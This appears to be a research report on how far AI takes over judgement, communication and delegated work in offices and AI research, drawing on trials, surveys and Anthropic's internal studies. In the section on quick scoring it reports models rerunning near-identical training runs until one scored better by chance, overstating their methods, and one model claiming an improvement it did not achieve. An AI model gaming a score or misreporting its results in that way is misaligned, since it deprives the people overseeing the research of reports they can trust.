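Similarity to later papers could also measure how conventional a proposal is, since an original one would count as a miss. *IdeaTaste* checked for this by having experts review proposals and papers without knowing which were which. Proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, so the agents probably hadn't found good ideas that the field had overlooked. But the reviewers were judging how likely the proposals were to succeed, and experts can misjudge unfamiliar ideas.

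How much of this work AI already does depends on how you count it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026 says that people still set research priorities at AI companies and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The Decoder reports a claim by Anthropic that people make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions in its research. These can both be true, because some decisions matter more than others. If a project has one decision about its goal and 30 about which experiment to run next, a person who makes only the first makes about 3 percent of the decisions but sets the goal for all 30 experiments.

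In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) expects the same division in safety research, where AI can take over tasks with a score to improve while people decide which scores are worth improving and why. People would have to make those decisions if AI couldn't make them well, but this isn't evidence that AI can't learn to.

### Deciding when work is good enough

The clearest failure of AI judgement so far is in deciding when a research question has been answered. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when the data given to a model have changed. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional computing power for experiments. The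 papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their initial hypotheses were also close to the authors' own. But the authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

The agents mostly went wrong in deciding when to stop. One had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no working signal existed, which one author called "a huge leap". Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, even though their papers were still below the standard they had been told to reach.

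The agents had other AI systems review their drafts, and one reviewer pointed out that six failed signals don't prove that no signal works. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. One also ran stronger experiments that its reviewer had demanded, but neither agent rethought the basic choice of data and methods. AI could therefore identify the flaws but didn't treat the serious ones as more important than the minor ones. Kirgis and colleagues add that a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts, so they don't show that AI can recognise good work.

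Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew that AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the questions their own way. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same respects. AI has done better against a lower standard. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes a system whose paper passed the first round of review at a workshop that accepts 70 percent of submissions. Conference review is also an unreliable test of whether work is good enough. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a rerun would reject about half of the accepted papers.

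### Choosing which advice to follow

The best-known evidence on judgement in business is a trial with an early model. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and co-authors (2023) gave some small business owners in Kenya an assistant based on GPT-4 that answered questions over WhatsApp. On average, it had no clear effect on their revenue and profits. It improved the performance of businesses that had been doing well by about 15 percent and worsened that of businesses that had been doing badly by about 8 percent.

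The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. Otis and co-authors traced the difference to which suggestions the owners picked and how they carried them out. An assistant might suggest discounts, advertising and a new product. All are sensible in general, but an owner with thin margins could lose money on the discounts. This fits the "bicycles for the mind" model, in which AI is usually worth more to people who choose well.

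The result is weaker than people often suggest, because it depends on comparing subgroups within one trial. It also doesn't show that a person has to do the choosing. The weaker owners chose badly, and a current model that could read their accounts might choose better for them. To test this, a trial would need a third group of owners who receive a single recommendation selected by AI.

### Whether quick scoring explains the pattern

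So far, AI has chosen well mainly where it could score the outcome quickly and with few resources. It succeeded when a test took about half an hour, and failed when it had only opinions to judge by, as with the rejected papers. If this is the right explanation, people will keep making the judgements in work where results come late, such as hiring or strategy, but not where results come quickly, such as advertising and software tuning.

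A test by Epoch AI is a partial exception, because AI did badly even though the test had a clear score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave two models 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a new way of training a language model. They compared the results with a recently published human method, unseen by either model, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, or 35 percent on a generous assessment that ignored how much its method slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one.

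Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated how new and useful the methods were. A person would have to check all the results before relying on any of them.

The problem was partly poor judgement and partly the difficulty of carrying out a good idea, since newer models that already knew about the human method still failed to match it fully. The agents may also have been able to make fewer attempts than Chen's, whose training runs took only half an hour.

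Quick scores may help AI improve on known methods but not invent new ones. In an experiment by the company Prime Intellect, models differed widely in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results, but none found a fundamentally new method. Chen's agents also stayed close to published work, and 98 percent of their methods for reducing sycophancy followed one earlier approach. This limit matters little for most office work, since a firm doesn't need to invent anything to choose between suppliers or page layouts.

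The explanation would be wrong if AI began to choose well without quick scores. A model that reached 77 percent on the research proposals would be some evidence of this, but it might only have learned the experts' conventions. A more convincing test would be to take pairs of proposals on which AI and the experts disagree, carry out both, and see whose choice worked better. *The Tasteful Agent* already shows that training on recorded outcomes improves choices on new tasks. If that improvement carries over to decisions whose results take years, slow feedback will do much less to keep judgement a human task than it seems to now.

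Slow feedback worsens people's judgement as well as AI's. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that if AI takes over safety research, its results could convince researchers that a dangerous system is safe, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. A firm that keeps a manager to approve AI's strategy faces a milder version of this risk, because the manager is responsible for the decision but may be no better than the AI at judging whether it is good.

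## Whether context, communication and trust stay with people

Even if a manager's judgement is no better than AI's, a firm may keep the manager because they know the client's history, they get on well with the client's staff and the client can hold them responsible. Better AI affects each of these reasons differently, although people often combine them into the single claim that office work needs a human touch. AI can learn a client's history if somebody has written it down, but even a perfect AI system doesn't hold a professional licence that can be taken away for bad work.

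### Why AI lacks context

Workers know many things about clients, colleagues and past decisions that their instructions leave out. Suppose a consultant has to write to a client about a late report. AI might not know what the consultant knows for several reasons:

| What the consultant knows | Why AI may not know it | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The contract allows a two-week delay | It has no access to the contract | Permission to read the file |
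| In March, the client agreed to drop a chapter | The message is one of thousands | Better search and memory |
| The finance director hates surprises | Nobody wrote it down | Recording more meetings, or asking the consultant |
| The chief executive is about to resign | The executive said so in confidence | The executive's trust |

Firms decide what AI can access, and they may have good reasons to keep it out of confidential files. Search and memory depend on AI's ability, and researchers now test them in imaginary companies. *OfficeTown* (2026) has 406 tasks from 23 simulated organisations and gives an agent the files, tools and records each task needs. *AutoBuddy* (2026) generates one employee's mail, chats, calendar and files, then checks whether the agent, without being given a task, notices what needs doing and does it. Noticing what needs doing is part of the work that tests of whole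 tasks usually leave out.

Agents can have access to the information they need and still fail to use it well. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) reports that when a task involves dozens of related files, agents often leave out critical information, contradict themselves or get facts wrong. According to *ShellBench* (2026), some of the 388 tasks in Workspace-Bench include several old versions of the same file, so an agent has to work out which one still applies. Agents have also done worse on tasks that require a conversation. In 2025 tests of customer-management work, cited in Tannenbaum's *Selling in the Wild* (2026), the leading agents completed just under 58 percent of tasks that came in a single message but about 35 percent of those that took several exchanges. Models have improved a lot since then, and these failures don't suggest a permanent limit.

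The tests can't measure knowledge that nobody recorded. *AutoBuddy* keeps a task only if it depends on a fact about the simulated company, and it works out the correct result from the company's records and rules. An agent with perfect search and memory could therefore get full marks. *WorkWorlds* (2026) objects that earlier simulated companies had no history of past operations and no employees with differing views. *MiniCorp* (2026) adds that even realistic tests such as GDPval end with a single deliverable, so the agent never has to deal with the consequences of its work as the business continues. High scores would show that AI can use a firm's records, but not that it has the unrecorded knowledge of a long-serving employee.

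Nobody has measured how much of that knowledge is missing from the records. Wong argues that some of it can't be recorded at all, but firms can capture part of the rest because skilled workers reveal more in what they write than they could explain if asked.

### Copying what skilled staff say

Customer support is the best-known example. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a company that sells business software. The workers, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions in chats that typically lasted about 40 minutes. In late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave some of them an assistant that used GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, to suggest replies.

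The developers trained the assistant on past chats labelled with their results, and gave more weight to chats by top performers. These workers tend to ask more questions before proposing a solution, and they know how to reassure a customer who feels stupid.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers with the AI assistant resolved 15 percent more issues per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 percent, while the most skilled fifth became no more productive and their customers became slightly less satisfied. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as workers with more than six months' experience without it. Less skilled workers also began to write more like skilled ones. Workers who had used the assistant for a few months stayed faster when it broke down, which suggests they had learned some of these habits, though breakdowns were rare and the estimates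 are imprecise.

Managers chose who got the assistant first, so better workers might have received it earlier. But a small randomised pilot and a randomised trial at Alibaba gave similar results. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that workers with AI suggestions in the Alibaba trial finished chats faster and got higher customer ratings, and that weaker workers improved most.

These studies show that AI can spread good communication skills, which makes them less scarce. They don't show that AI could have handled the chats alone. The workers at the software company followed only 38 percent of the AI's suggestions, and they remained responsible for everything they sent.

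### Interviews by AI

AI conducted whole job interviews in a field experiment reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026). A recruitment firm filling entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The voice agent told applicants at the start that it was an AI, and it followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and made every hiring decision.

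*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes a direct comparison of human and AI interviewers covering 53,660 applications. Recruiters offered jobs to 9.73 percent of applicants interviewed by AI and 8.70 percent of those interviewed by a person, a relative increase of 12 percent. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 percent more likely to start a job and 17 percent more likely to stay in it for a month.

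Most of these gains came from the extra offers. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6 percent more likely to start. Multiplying the two effects gives 1.12 × 1.06, or about 1.19, which is close to the total increase in starts. Those interviewed by AI who accepted an offer were also 6 percent more likely to be in the job a month later, and the revised paper finds that hires were no less productive. This suggests that recruiters hadn't simply lowered their standards.

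The voice agent's main advantage was consistency. On average, its interviews covered more of the required topics and drew out more of the information recruiters use. About half of the firm's recruiters had expected applicants interviewed by AI to leave sooner, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*. The result is strong evidence for short, structured interviews that a firm repeats thousands of times, but much weaker evidence for hiring a finance director, where a good interviewer may need to abandon the guide. Jabarian has taken an unpaid advisory role at the firm since the experiment ended.

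### A colleague or an AI system

People also communicate with colleagues, partly to share expertise. *The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a 2024 experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In it, 791 professionals had a day to develop a solution to a real problem in their business unit, such as an idea for a new product. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one researcher and one commercial specialist. Half of each group had an assistant based on GPT-4. Experts then graded the results without knowing who had used AI.

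| Who did the work | Quality compared with one person without AI (standard deviations) | Share of solutions in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person | – | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

Adding a second person raised average quality by 0.24 without AI, but by only 0.02 with it. AI also supplied some of the missing expertise. Researchers working alone usually proposed technical solutions and commercial staff proposed marketing ones, but this difference disappeared when they had AI. People working alone with AI reported a bigger rise in enthusiasm than pairs without it.

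Pairs with AI produced the most top solutions, but two people working separately with AI would have been as likely to produce one. The chance that at least one of them reached the top tenth would have been 1 − 0.923², or about 15 percent, the same as for a pair. That weakens the case for keeping teams, although the firm would then have had to recognise the better solution, and AI didn't help with that. Pairs without AI picked the best of their own five ideas about half of the time, while people with AI did so about 37 percent of the time.

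The experiment probably understates what colleagues contribute. It paired people at random for one day, so they lacked the shared history that makes a long-standing colleague useful. Solutions written with AI were also more than twice as long, and the graders may have scored longer solutions higher.

### Persuasion, negotiation and keeping a promise

AI now persuades strangers in text better than experts do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change the political opinions of thousands of British participants in short online chats. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, AI moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, and professional fundraisers by 6.9.

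AI was also better than professional fundraisers at raising money. The fundraisers had worked for a company that used to collect for Save the Children, and participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to that charity. A chat with AI increased the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a chat with a fundraiser. Participants rated AI as more empathetic than the fundraisers.

AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Chats with more factual claims changed opinions more, and participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect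 had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and people's from 7.3 to a level indistinguishable from zero.

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI callers collected substantially less money from late borrowers than human callers did. Much of the gap closed when people took over after six days. But a year later, borrowers whom AI had called first had repaid 1 percent less of the original late payment, and they were more likely to miss later payments.

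AI may have succeeded with donors and failed with debtors because the donors gave pennies straight after the chat, while the debtors had to find the money and keep their word afterwards. A promise to a machine may feel less binding, and if so, a more fluent AI caller wouldn't solve the problem. The AI callers may also have been bad at phone calls, which better technology would fix. For negotiation, *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) treats it as an open question whether people respond to warmth or dominance from AI as they would from a person.

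Hackenburg's participants were all strangers to whoever was persuading them. Much office communication is between people who expect to deal with each other for years, and no experiment here tests whether AI can build or replace that kind of relationship.

### Whether customers want a person

Even if AI does a job equally well, customers may want a person to do it. In a 2019 field experiment that Tannenbaum describes, chatbots sold as many loan renewals as proficient workers when customers didn't know they were talking to a machine. Telling customers beforehand cut purchases by about 80 percent, even though the technology was the same.

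More recent results are much more favourable to AI. Among the job applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78 percent chose AI, though some may have done so because it was always available. Five percent of applicants in AI interviews ended them because they didn't want to talk to a machine. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-written doesn't make it less persuasive.

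Tannenbaum's 2026 trial compared an AI sales agent with human chat staff on 20 websites. The agent disclosed that it was an AI, and 11.26 percent of the visitors who chatted with it bought something, made a booking or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20 percent of those who chatted with staff. Tannenbaum works for the company that sells the agent, so the result needs independent confirmation. The comparison also covers only visitors who started a chat, and those willing to chat with an AI may have differed from those who chatted with staff.

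Some people object on principle to AI doing certain jobs, whatever the quality of its work. In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley tried to separate these objections from doubts about AI's performance, which should fade as AI improves. Their US survey collected 23,570 ratings of 940 occupations, according to *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). Respondents supported automating 30 percent of the occupations with the AI of the time, and 58 percent when Friis and Riley described AI as better and cheaper than people. Respondents found it morally wrong to automate 12 percent of the occupations, including caregiving, therapy and religious leadership, however well AI performed.

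Most resistance therefore seems to come from doubts about quality, and few of the protected occupations are typical office jobs. Stated principles may also be a poor guide to behaviour, since respondents gave up nothing by objecting. The survey covered occupations rather than tasks, and someone who is appalled by an AI therapist may not mind if AI writes up the therapist's notes.

Workers can also be reluctant to use AI for reasons unrelated to its ability. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. They worried about how using AI would look, so they followed the recommendations less often and kept more of the task themselves when their evaluator could see that they were relying on AI. Their work got worse as a result.

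### Liability and sign-off

A customer can't sue an AI system, and a professional body can't strike one off its register. If AI prepares a company's accounts that mislead a bank, the bank has to claim against the accountant who signed them, the accountant's firm or another business behind the work. Markus' Academy reports that Garicano asked in his Princeton talk who pays when an agent breaks a contract or harms an outsider, and gave this as one reason AI cannot hold authority. A signature identifies somebody who will pay and gives that person a reason to check the work, because their money and licence are at risk.

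How much people check AI's work depends on how good AI is. Suppose AI prepares tax returns and an accountant signs them. Each missed error costs the accountant $20,000, and each hour of checking costs $60 and halves the chance of missing an error.

| AI's returns with a serious error | Cheapest amount of checking per return | Cost of checking plus expected claims |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3 hours | $280 |
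| 1% | 1 hour | $160 |
| 0.25% | None | $50 |

The accountant is responsible for the return in every case, but stops doing any work on it once errors are rare enough. The accountant is then in effect selling insurance worth $50 per return, which an insurer or the AI company could sell instead. Only a law or professional rule requiring a licensed person's signature would keep the accountant involved. A rule could also require the accountant to review each return properly, but regulators would find it hard to tell a careful review from a quick glance.

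Firms can also keep the decision with a person and give AI all the work that leads up to it, as the recruitment firm did. Interviewing is one of the most labour-intensive parts of hiring, so a rule that required a person only for the decision would leave recruiters with much less to do.

Garicano's other reasons are that people share private information only with someone they trust, and that they judge the process when they can't judge the outcome. The interview experiment raises doubts about both. Applicants gave the AI interviewer more job-relevant information, and 3.3 percent reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0 percent with human interviewers. But applicants want an interviewer to know their strengths, whereas a chief executive who plans to resign has good reason to keep quiet. Applicants also knew that a person would make the final decision, so they might have felt differently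 if AI had been rejecting them.

### Which barriers better AI would remove

| Why a person keeps the task | Would better AI be enough? | What else might have to change |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't find or remember what the firm has recorded | Yes | Nothing |
| AI explains, listens or persuades less well | Yes | Nothing |
| The firm won't give AI access | No | The firm's rules on confidentiality |
| Nobody recorded the information | Only partly | What people write down or record |
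| People confide only in someone they trust | No | Their trust in AI and in whoever runs it |
| Customers doubt AI's quality | Yes, once they notice | Their experience of using it |
| Customers object on principle | No | Their moral views |
| The law requires a person to sign | No | The law |

Trust in AI seems to grow with use. The support workers who at first followed fewer than a fifth of the assistant's suggestions followed over 50 percent more by the fifth month. The radiologists who used AI to look for blocked lung arteries also rejected fewer of its warnings over time. But people can come to trust it too much. The best support workers also came to follow more suggestions, even though the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their chats.

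There is less evidence about customers. Disclosing a chatbot carried a large penalty in 2019, while disclosed AI got good results in 2026. Attitudes may have changed, but the later systems were also far better and did different work. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to offer the same customers the same service repeatedly and see whether they still asked for a person. Friis and Riley varied how good they said AI was, but not how much experience respondents had with it. Moral objections that survive better AI might therefore still weaken or harden as people get used to it.

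Customers may not get a person even if they would prefer one. In Tannenbaum's trial, a chat with AI cost 1.8 percent as much as a chat with staff. With a difference that large, a mild preference won't keep many people in work unless customers are willing to pay the extra cost.

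## What workers and firms hand over in practice

Workers and firms give AI much less of their work than it could do. TechInformed reports that Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory found in early 2026 that people used Claude for 33 percent of the tasks in computing and mathematical jobs, although a language model could in theory help with 94 percent. Better AI will close that gap only if people hold back because AI does the work badly. They may instead never have tried it, not be allowed to use it, or like doing the task themselves.

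Researchers measure AI use by surveying workers, reading chat logs or studying particular firms. Surveys can include people who never use AI. Logs show what users typed, but not what they did with the answer. Researchers inside a firm can track what happens after that, but the firms they study are usually keen on AI.

### A national survey by task

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) published the first national figures on AI use by task in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* They surveyed about 5,000 US adults under 65 in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers named their occupation and saw its ten most important activities from O*NET. They ticked the activities they did, then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI.

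In May 2026, 45 percent of workers used AI for their job. The activities with the highest rates of AI use were reading documents to gather technical information and preparing research reports, both at about 61 percent. Fewer than 3 percent of activities had a rate above 50 percent. None of the workers surveyed used AI for driving trucks to work sites or collecting specimens from patients.

Rates of AI use reach higher levels for whole occupations than for single activities. About 87 percent of computer research scientists and 80 percent of chief executives used AI at work, compared with 8 percent of receptionists. An occupation can have a higher rate than any single activity within it, because one worker may use AI for reports and another for data.

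These rates count the people who use AI, so they don't show how much of an activity AI does. An analyst who asks for a better word and one who pastes in a whole AI-written report both count as users. The survey also misses AI that people don't notice, such as writing suggestions built into other software, so Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound.

### How well exposure predicts use

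Bick and colleagues compared these rates with several sets of exposure scores. The best set explained 53 percent of the differences in use between occupations. The 2023 scores by Eloundou and colleagues explained 50 percent of the differences between occupations and 44 percent of those between activities when tasks that needed extra software got full credit, but less than 7 percent of either when those tasks got none. Much of the software that was missing in early 2023 now exists, which may be why the full-credit scores do better.

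Exposure scores are much worse at predicting whether a particular worker uses AI. A worker's detailed occupation explains about 18 percent of the variation in whether they use AI at work, and the best exposure score explains about 9 percent.

The largest errors show where something other than AI's ability matters. Bick and colleagues calculated the rate of use that each occupation's exposure score would predict:

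| Occupation | Predicted use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Special education teachers | 39% | 71% |

Clerical workers use AI less than predicted, and Bick and colleagues suggest that confidentiality rules, fixed procedures and limited technical skills hold them back. Workers who use it more than predicted tend to have more freedom in how they do their jobs. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't ask people why they avoid AI. Some of the gaps between actual and predicted use are probably noise. Construction equipment operators had a usage rate of 61 percent, against a predicted 20 percent. The comparison includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, where a rate near 50 percent could be off by more than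 20 points either way.

Customer service representatives may also report low use of AI because their company's chatbot answers the simple questions before they reach a person. AI is then doing part of the job, but the representatives can truthfully say they don't use it. A survey of workers can therefore miss the AI that firms use in place of workers.

### Why chat logs misclassify work

Companies that run chatbots can count millions of real conversations instead of relying on what workers remember. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with published figures from the logs of ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Copilot across 332 kinds of activity. The correlation with the survey was 0.34 for Claude and about 0.1 for the other two. Correlations between the logs themselves were also low, ranging from 0.08 to 0.38.

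Much of the disagreement seems to come from how O*NET describes work. Its activities combine an action with a purpose, and the purpose depends on the occupation. When an economics professor asks a chatbot to help analyse data for a paper, the matching O*NET activity would be researching a topic in the professor's field. But the program that classifies the chat usually has no information about the user's occupation, so it labels the chat as analysing data, an activity O*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

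Generic activities therefore include chats from all kinds of jobs. Editing documents accounts for 15 percent of use in the ChatGPT figures, but only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations whose O*NET list includes it. Lawyers and scientists often edit, but O*NET treats their editing as part of drafting legal documents or writing up research.

When lawyers use ChatGPT to edit, "editing" is a fair description of what ChatGPT does, but researchers who use such labels to infer which occupations use AI wrongly attribute the lawyers' chats to editors. Several studies of AI and employment use occupation figures made this way. Demirer and colleagues' evidence that AI use clusters in neighbouring steps also relies partly on records of Claude use.

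Logs also count chats, not workers. Suppose 100 people write reports, and 60 of them use AI for one chat each per week. Another 20 people write software, and 10 of them use AI for 20 chats each per week. Programming then makes up 200 of the 260 weekly chats, or 77 percent, even though only 10 of the 70 AI users are programmers and a smaller share of programmers (50 percent) than report writers (60 percent) use AI.

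### Automation and augmentation in Claude's logs

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on Claude use, tries to measure whether people hand tasks over to AI or work on them with it. A language model sorts each conversation into one of five patterns. Two count as automation. In a "directive" conversation, the user gives an instruction and takes the result, and in a "feedback loop", the user mostly passes back results such as error messages until the task is done. The other three, which count as augmentation, are refining work with Claude, asking it for an explanation, and asking it to check the user's own work.

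The first edition, in February 2025, put automation at 43 percent of conversations. In September 2025, Anthropic put it at about 50 percent in the Claude app. The January 2026 edition put it at 45 percent, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* describes as a shift back towards collaboration. AI improved a great deal over that year, so these figures don't show that better models steadily turn collaboration into automation within a chat app. Better models may still do so in work generally, because people can move the tasks they want to automate out of the app.

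Businesses can connect their own software to Claude through a programming interface (API) instead of typing into a chat window. The September 2025 edition classed 77 percent of this business use as automation. The difference from chat use reflects the product as much as the tasks, because when a firm's software sends Claude an invoice and stores the reply, nobody is there to refine the answer. According to PYMNTS, business use was concentrated in a limited set of tasks, and few firms automated a whole process.

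The classification covers only what happens in the conversation. If a consultant asks for a draft, copies it out and spends two hours rewriting it, the conversation looks like automation. It would look like augmentation if a user discussed a draft with Claude for ten rounds and then sent it without reading the final version. Anthropic acknowledged this problem when it began interviewing users about what they did with Claude's output afterwards.

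Claude's users also aren't a cross-section of the workforce. In the January edition, five US states accounted for about half of the country's use but only 38 percent of its working-age population. Anthropic says people who use Claude Code, its agentic programming tool, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Much use of the ordinary app isn't for work. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) found that requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average.

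Anthropic reported in its January 2026 index that the tasks people bring to Claude need more education than the average task. Without those tasks, some jobs would lose skilled work, while others would lose simple tasks. A travel agent, for example, would lose the complicated planning but keep buying tickets. This calculation assumes that people stop doing every task they use Claude for, which is doubtful because about half of the conversations are collaborative.

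McCrory points out that no O*NET occupation has all of its tasks handled by Claude, and he sees this as one reason AI hasn't eliminated more jobs (Fortune, 2026). But a single task that nobody does through a chatbot, such as greeting visitors, is enough to keep an occupation from being fully covered, so the finding could hold even if Claude handled most of the tasks in every occupation.

### What Anthropic's engineers kept in 2025

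In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic, 2025). They said they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

Many of the engineers chose to delegate work that was easy to check, separate from the rest of a project, or unlikely to suffer much from mistakes, such as code they would soon throw away. They also delegated boring work. Some used Claude for things they knew little about, while others avoided this because they couldn't tell whether the answer was right. One security engineer said Claude had proposed the kind of clever but dangerous idea that a talented junior might have, and that only someone with experience would recognise the problem.

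The engineers kept high-level planning and design decisions that depended on "taste" or knowledge of the organisation. They also kept some tasks that Claude could probably have done. One didn't use AI for anything that would take less than ten minutes. Another knew the team's code so well that doing the job was quicker than explaining it. Garicano and colleagues describe this drawback of splitting work, which here is the time the engineer spends writing instructions.

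Engineers quickly started to use Claude for work they described as their own. In six months, planning and design grew from 1 to 10 percent of Claude Code use, and building new features grew from 14 to 37 percent. These are shares of AI use, so they don't show how much planning people still did without AI. One engineer compared the change to using Google Maps at first only for unfamiliar routes and later for the daily commute.

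The engineers estimated that another 27 percent of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it. They built small tools and fixed minor faults that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Some AI use therefore replaces no human work, and nobody can distinguish it from the rest using a log.

### Human attention as the limit on agents

A year later, the same company had far more capable agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, the agents that employees direct interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The ratio excludes agents that run entirely by themselves. It also doesn't measure who does most of the work, since an agent's hour may be worth much more or much less than a person's. The study combined usage records with calendars, staff surveys, hiring scorecards and 17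 long interviews, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a report by the Chinese news outlet 华尔街见闻.

*An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80 percent of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck.

A simple example shows what this means. Suppose an agent works for 10 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a person's attention before it can start another round. One person can keep three such agents going. With ten agents, each has to queue:

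| Agents | Agent's work per round | Attention per round | Share of time agents wait | Rounds finished per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 33% | 4 |
| 3 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 33% | 12 |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 80% | 12 |
| 10 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 90% | 12 |
| 10 | 10 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 60% | 24 |

Using more than three agents increases the time they spend waiting but not output, and faster agents don't raise output either. Output doubles only when each round needs half as much human attention. The waiting may not be a problem, because an idle agent costs little. Hochstein (2026) notes in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

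Human attention limits output as long as agents need so much of it. In the 2025 study, the number of actions Claude Code took before it needed a person rose over six months from about 10 to about 20. If each interruption takes as long as before, that halves the attention needed per action. The limit exists because agents still can't decide or check some things themselves, so it is no reason to expect people to stay in charge for good.

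People can also save attention by checking less. Even for non-technical staff, reading everything their agents write would take half the working week. Employees have responded with what the study calls "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents' progress and building tools that show what the agents are doing. Meta-work rose from 10 to 22 percent of interactive Claude sessions. Because employees do this work with Claude, they are already using AI for part of the supervision.

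Hochstein links this to safety research from the 1980s, which found that new automation changes people's work rather than simply reducing it. At Anthropic, some of the new work is with other people. The median employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who don't manage anyone spend 16 percent more. The company roughly tripled in size over that year, so some of the increase would probably have happened without agents.

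Some employees have handed over a task completely. A product design team used to write short texts for Anthropic's website, including the greetings on Claude's home page. In spring 2026, it gave this work to AI and moved on to writing instructions and tests for Claude. Staff with at least a year at the company were 50 percent more likely to change departments in a given month than they had been in 2025. Anthropic is growing fast, so it can find new work for people more easily than most employers can.

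Hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, relative to technical expertise and the ability to carry out a design. This fits the view that judgement stays scarce better than the view that expertise decides who keeps the work. But managers in a company full of experts may take expertise for granted. Their preferences also reflect what they believe people will be needed for, and they could be wrong about how long AI will lack autonomy and judgement.

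The study found that employees produced more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts as they took up new AI tools. It followed the same people over time, so the result isn't due only to more capable employees using more AI. The number of changes engineers made to the company's code rose fivefold in six months. This figure overstates the gain if agents make many small changes or create work that someone has to fix later.

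### How other firms divide the work

Anthropic is an extreme case, because its staff have early access to its models and feel pressure to use them for everything. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) covers a wider range of employers. Its economists carried out 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, and they describe three approaches: top-down automation, experiments by staff, and reorganising the workplace around AI. *Humans in the Loop*, a 2026 MIT IPC study of how organisations adopt AI, also separates top-down from bottom-up adoption.

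The most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles, as the theories of bundled tasks would predict. If a firm gives workers a chatbot and changes nothing else, it gains only on the tasks each worker can separate from the rest of their job. The interviews can't show that reorganising caused the gains, since firms that already saw large benefits had more reason to reorganise.

One approach was to "shift people's jobs toward the tasks that AI can't yet accomplish" (quoted in Cawley, 2026, *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*). Under this rule, people keep the tasks AI does badly, whether or not they are good at them or enjoy them. The word "yet" implies that the firm will have to redraw jobs each time AI improves.

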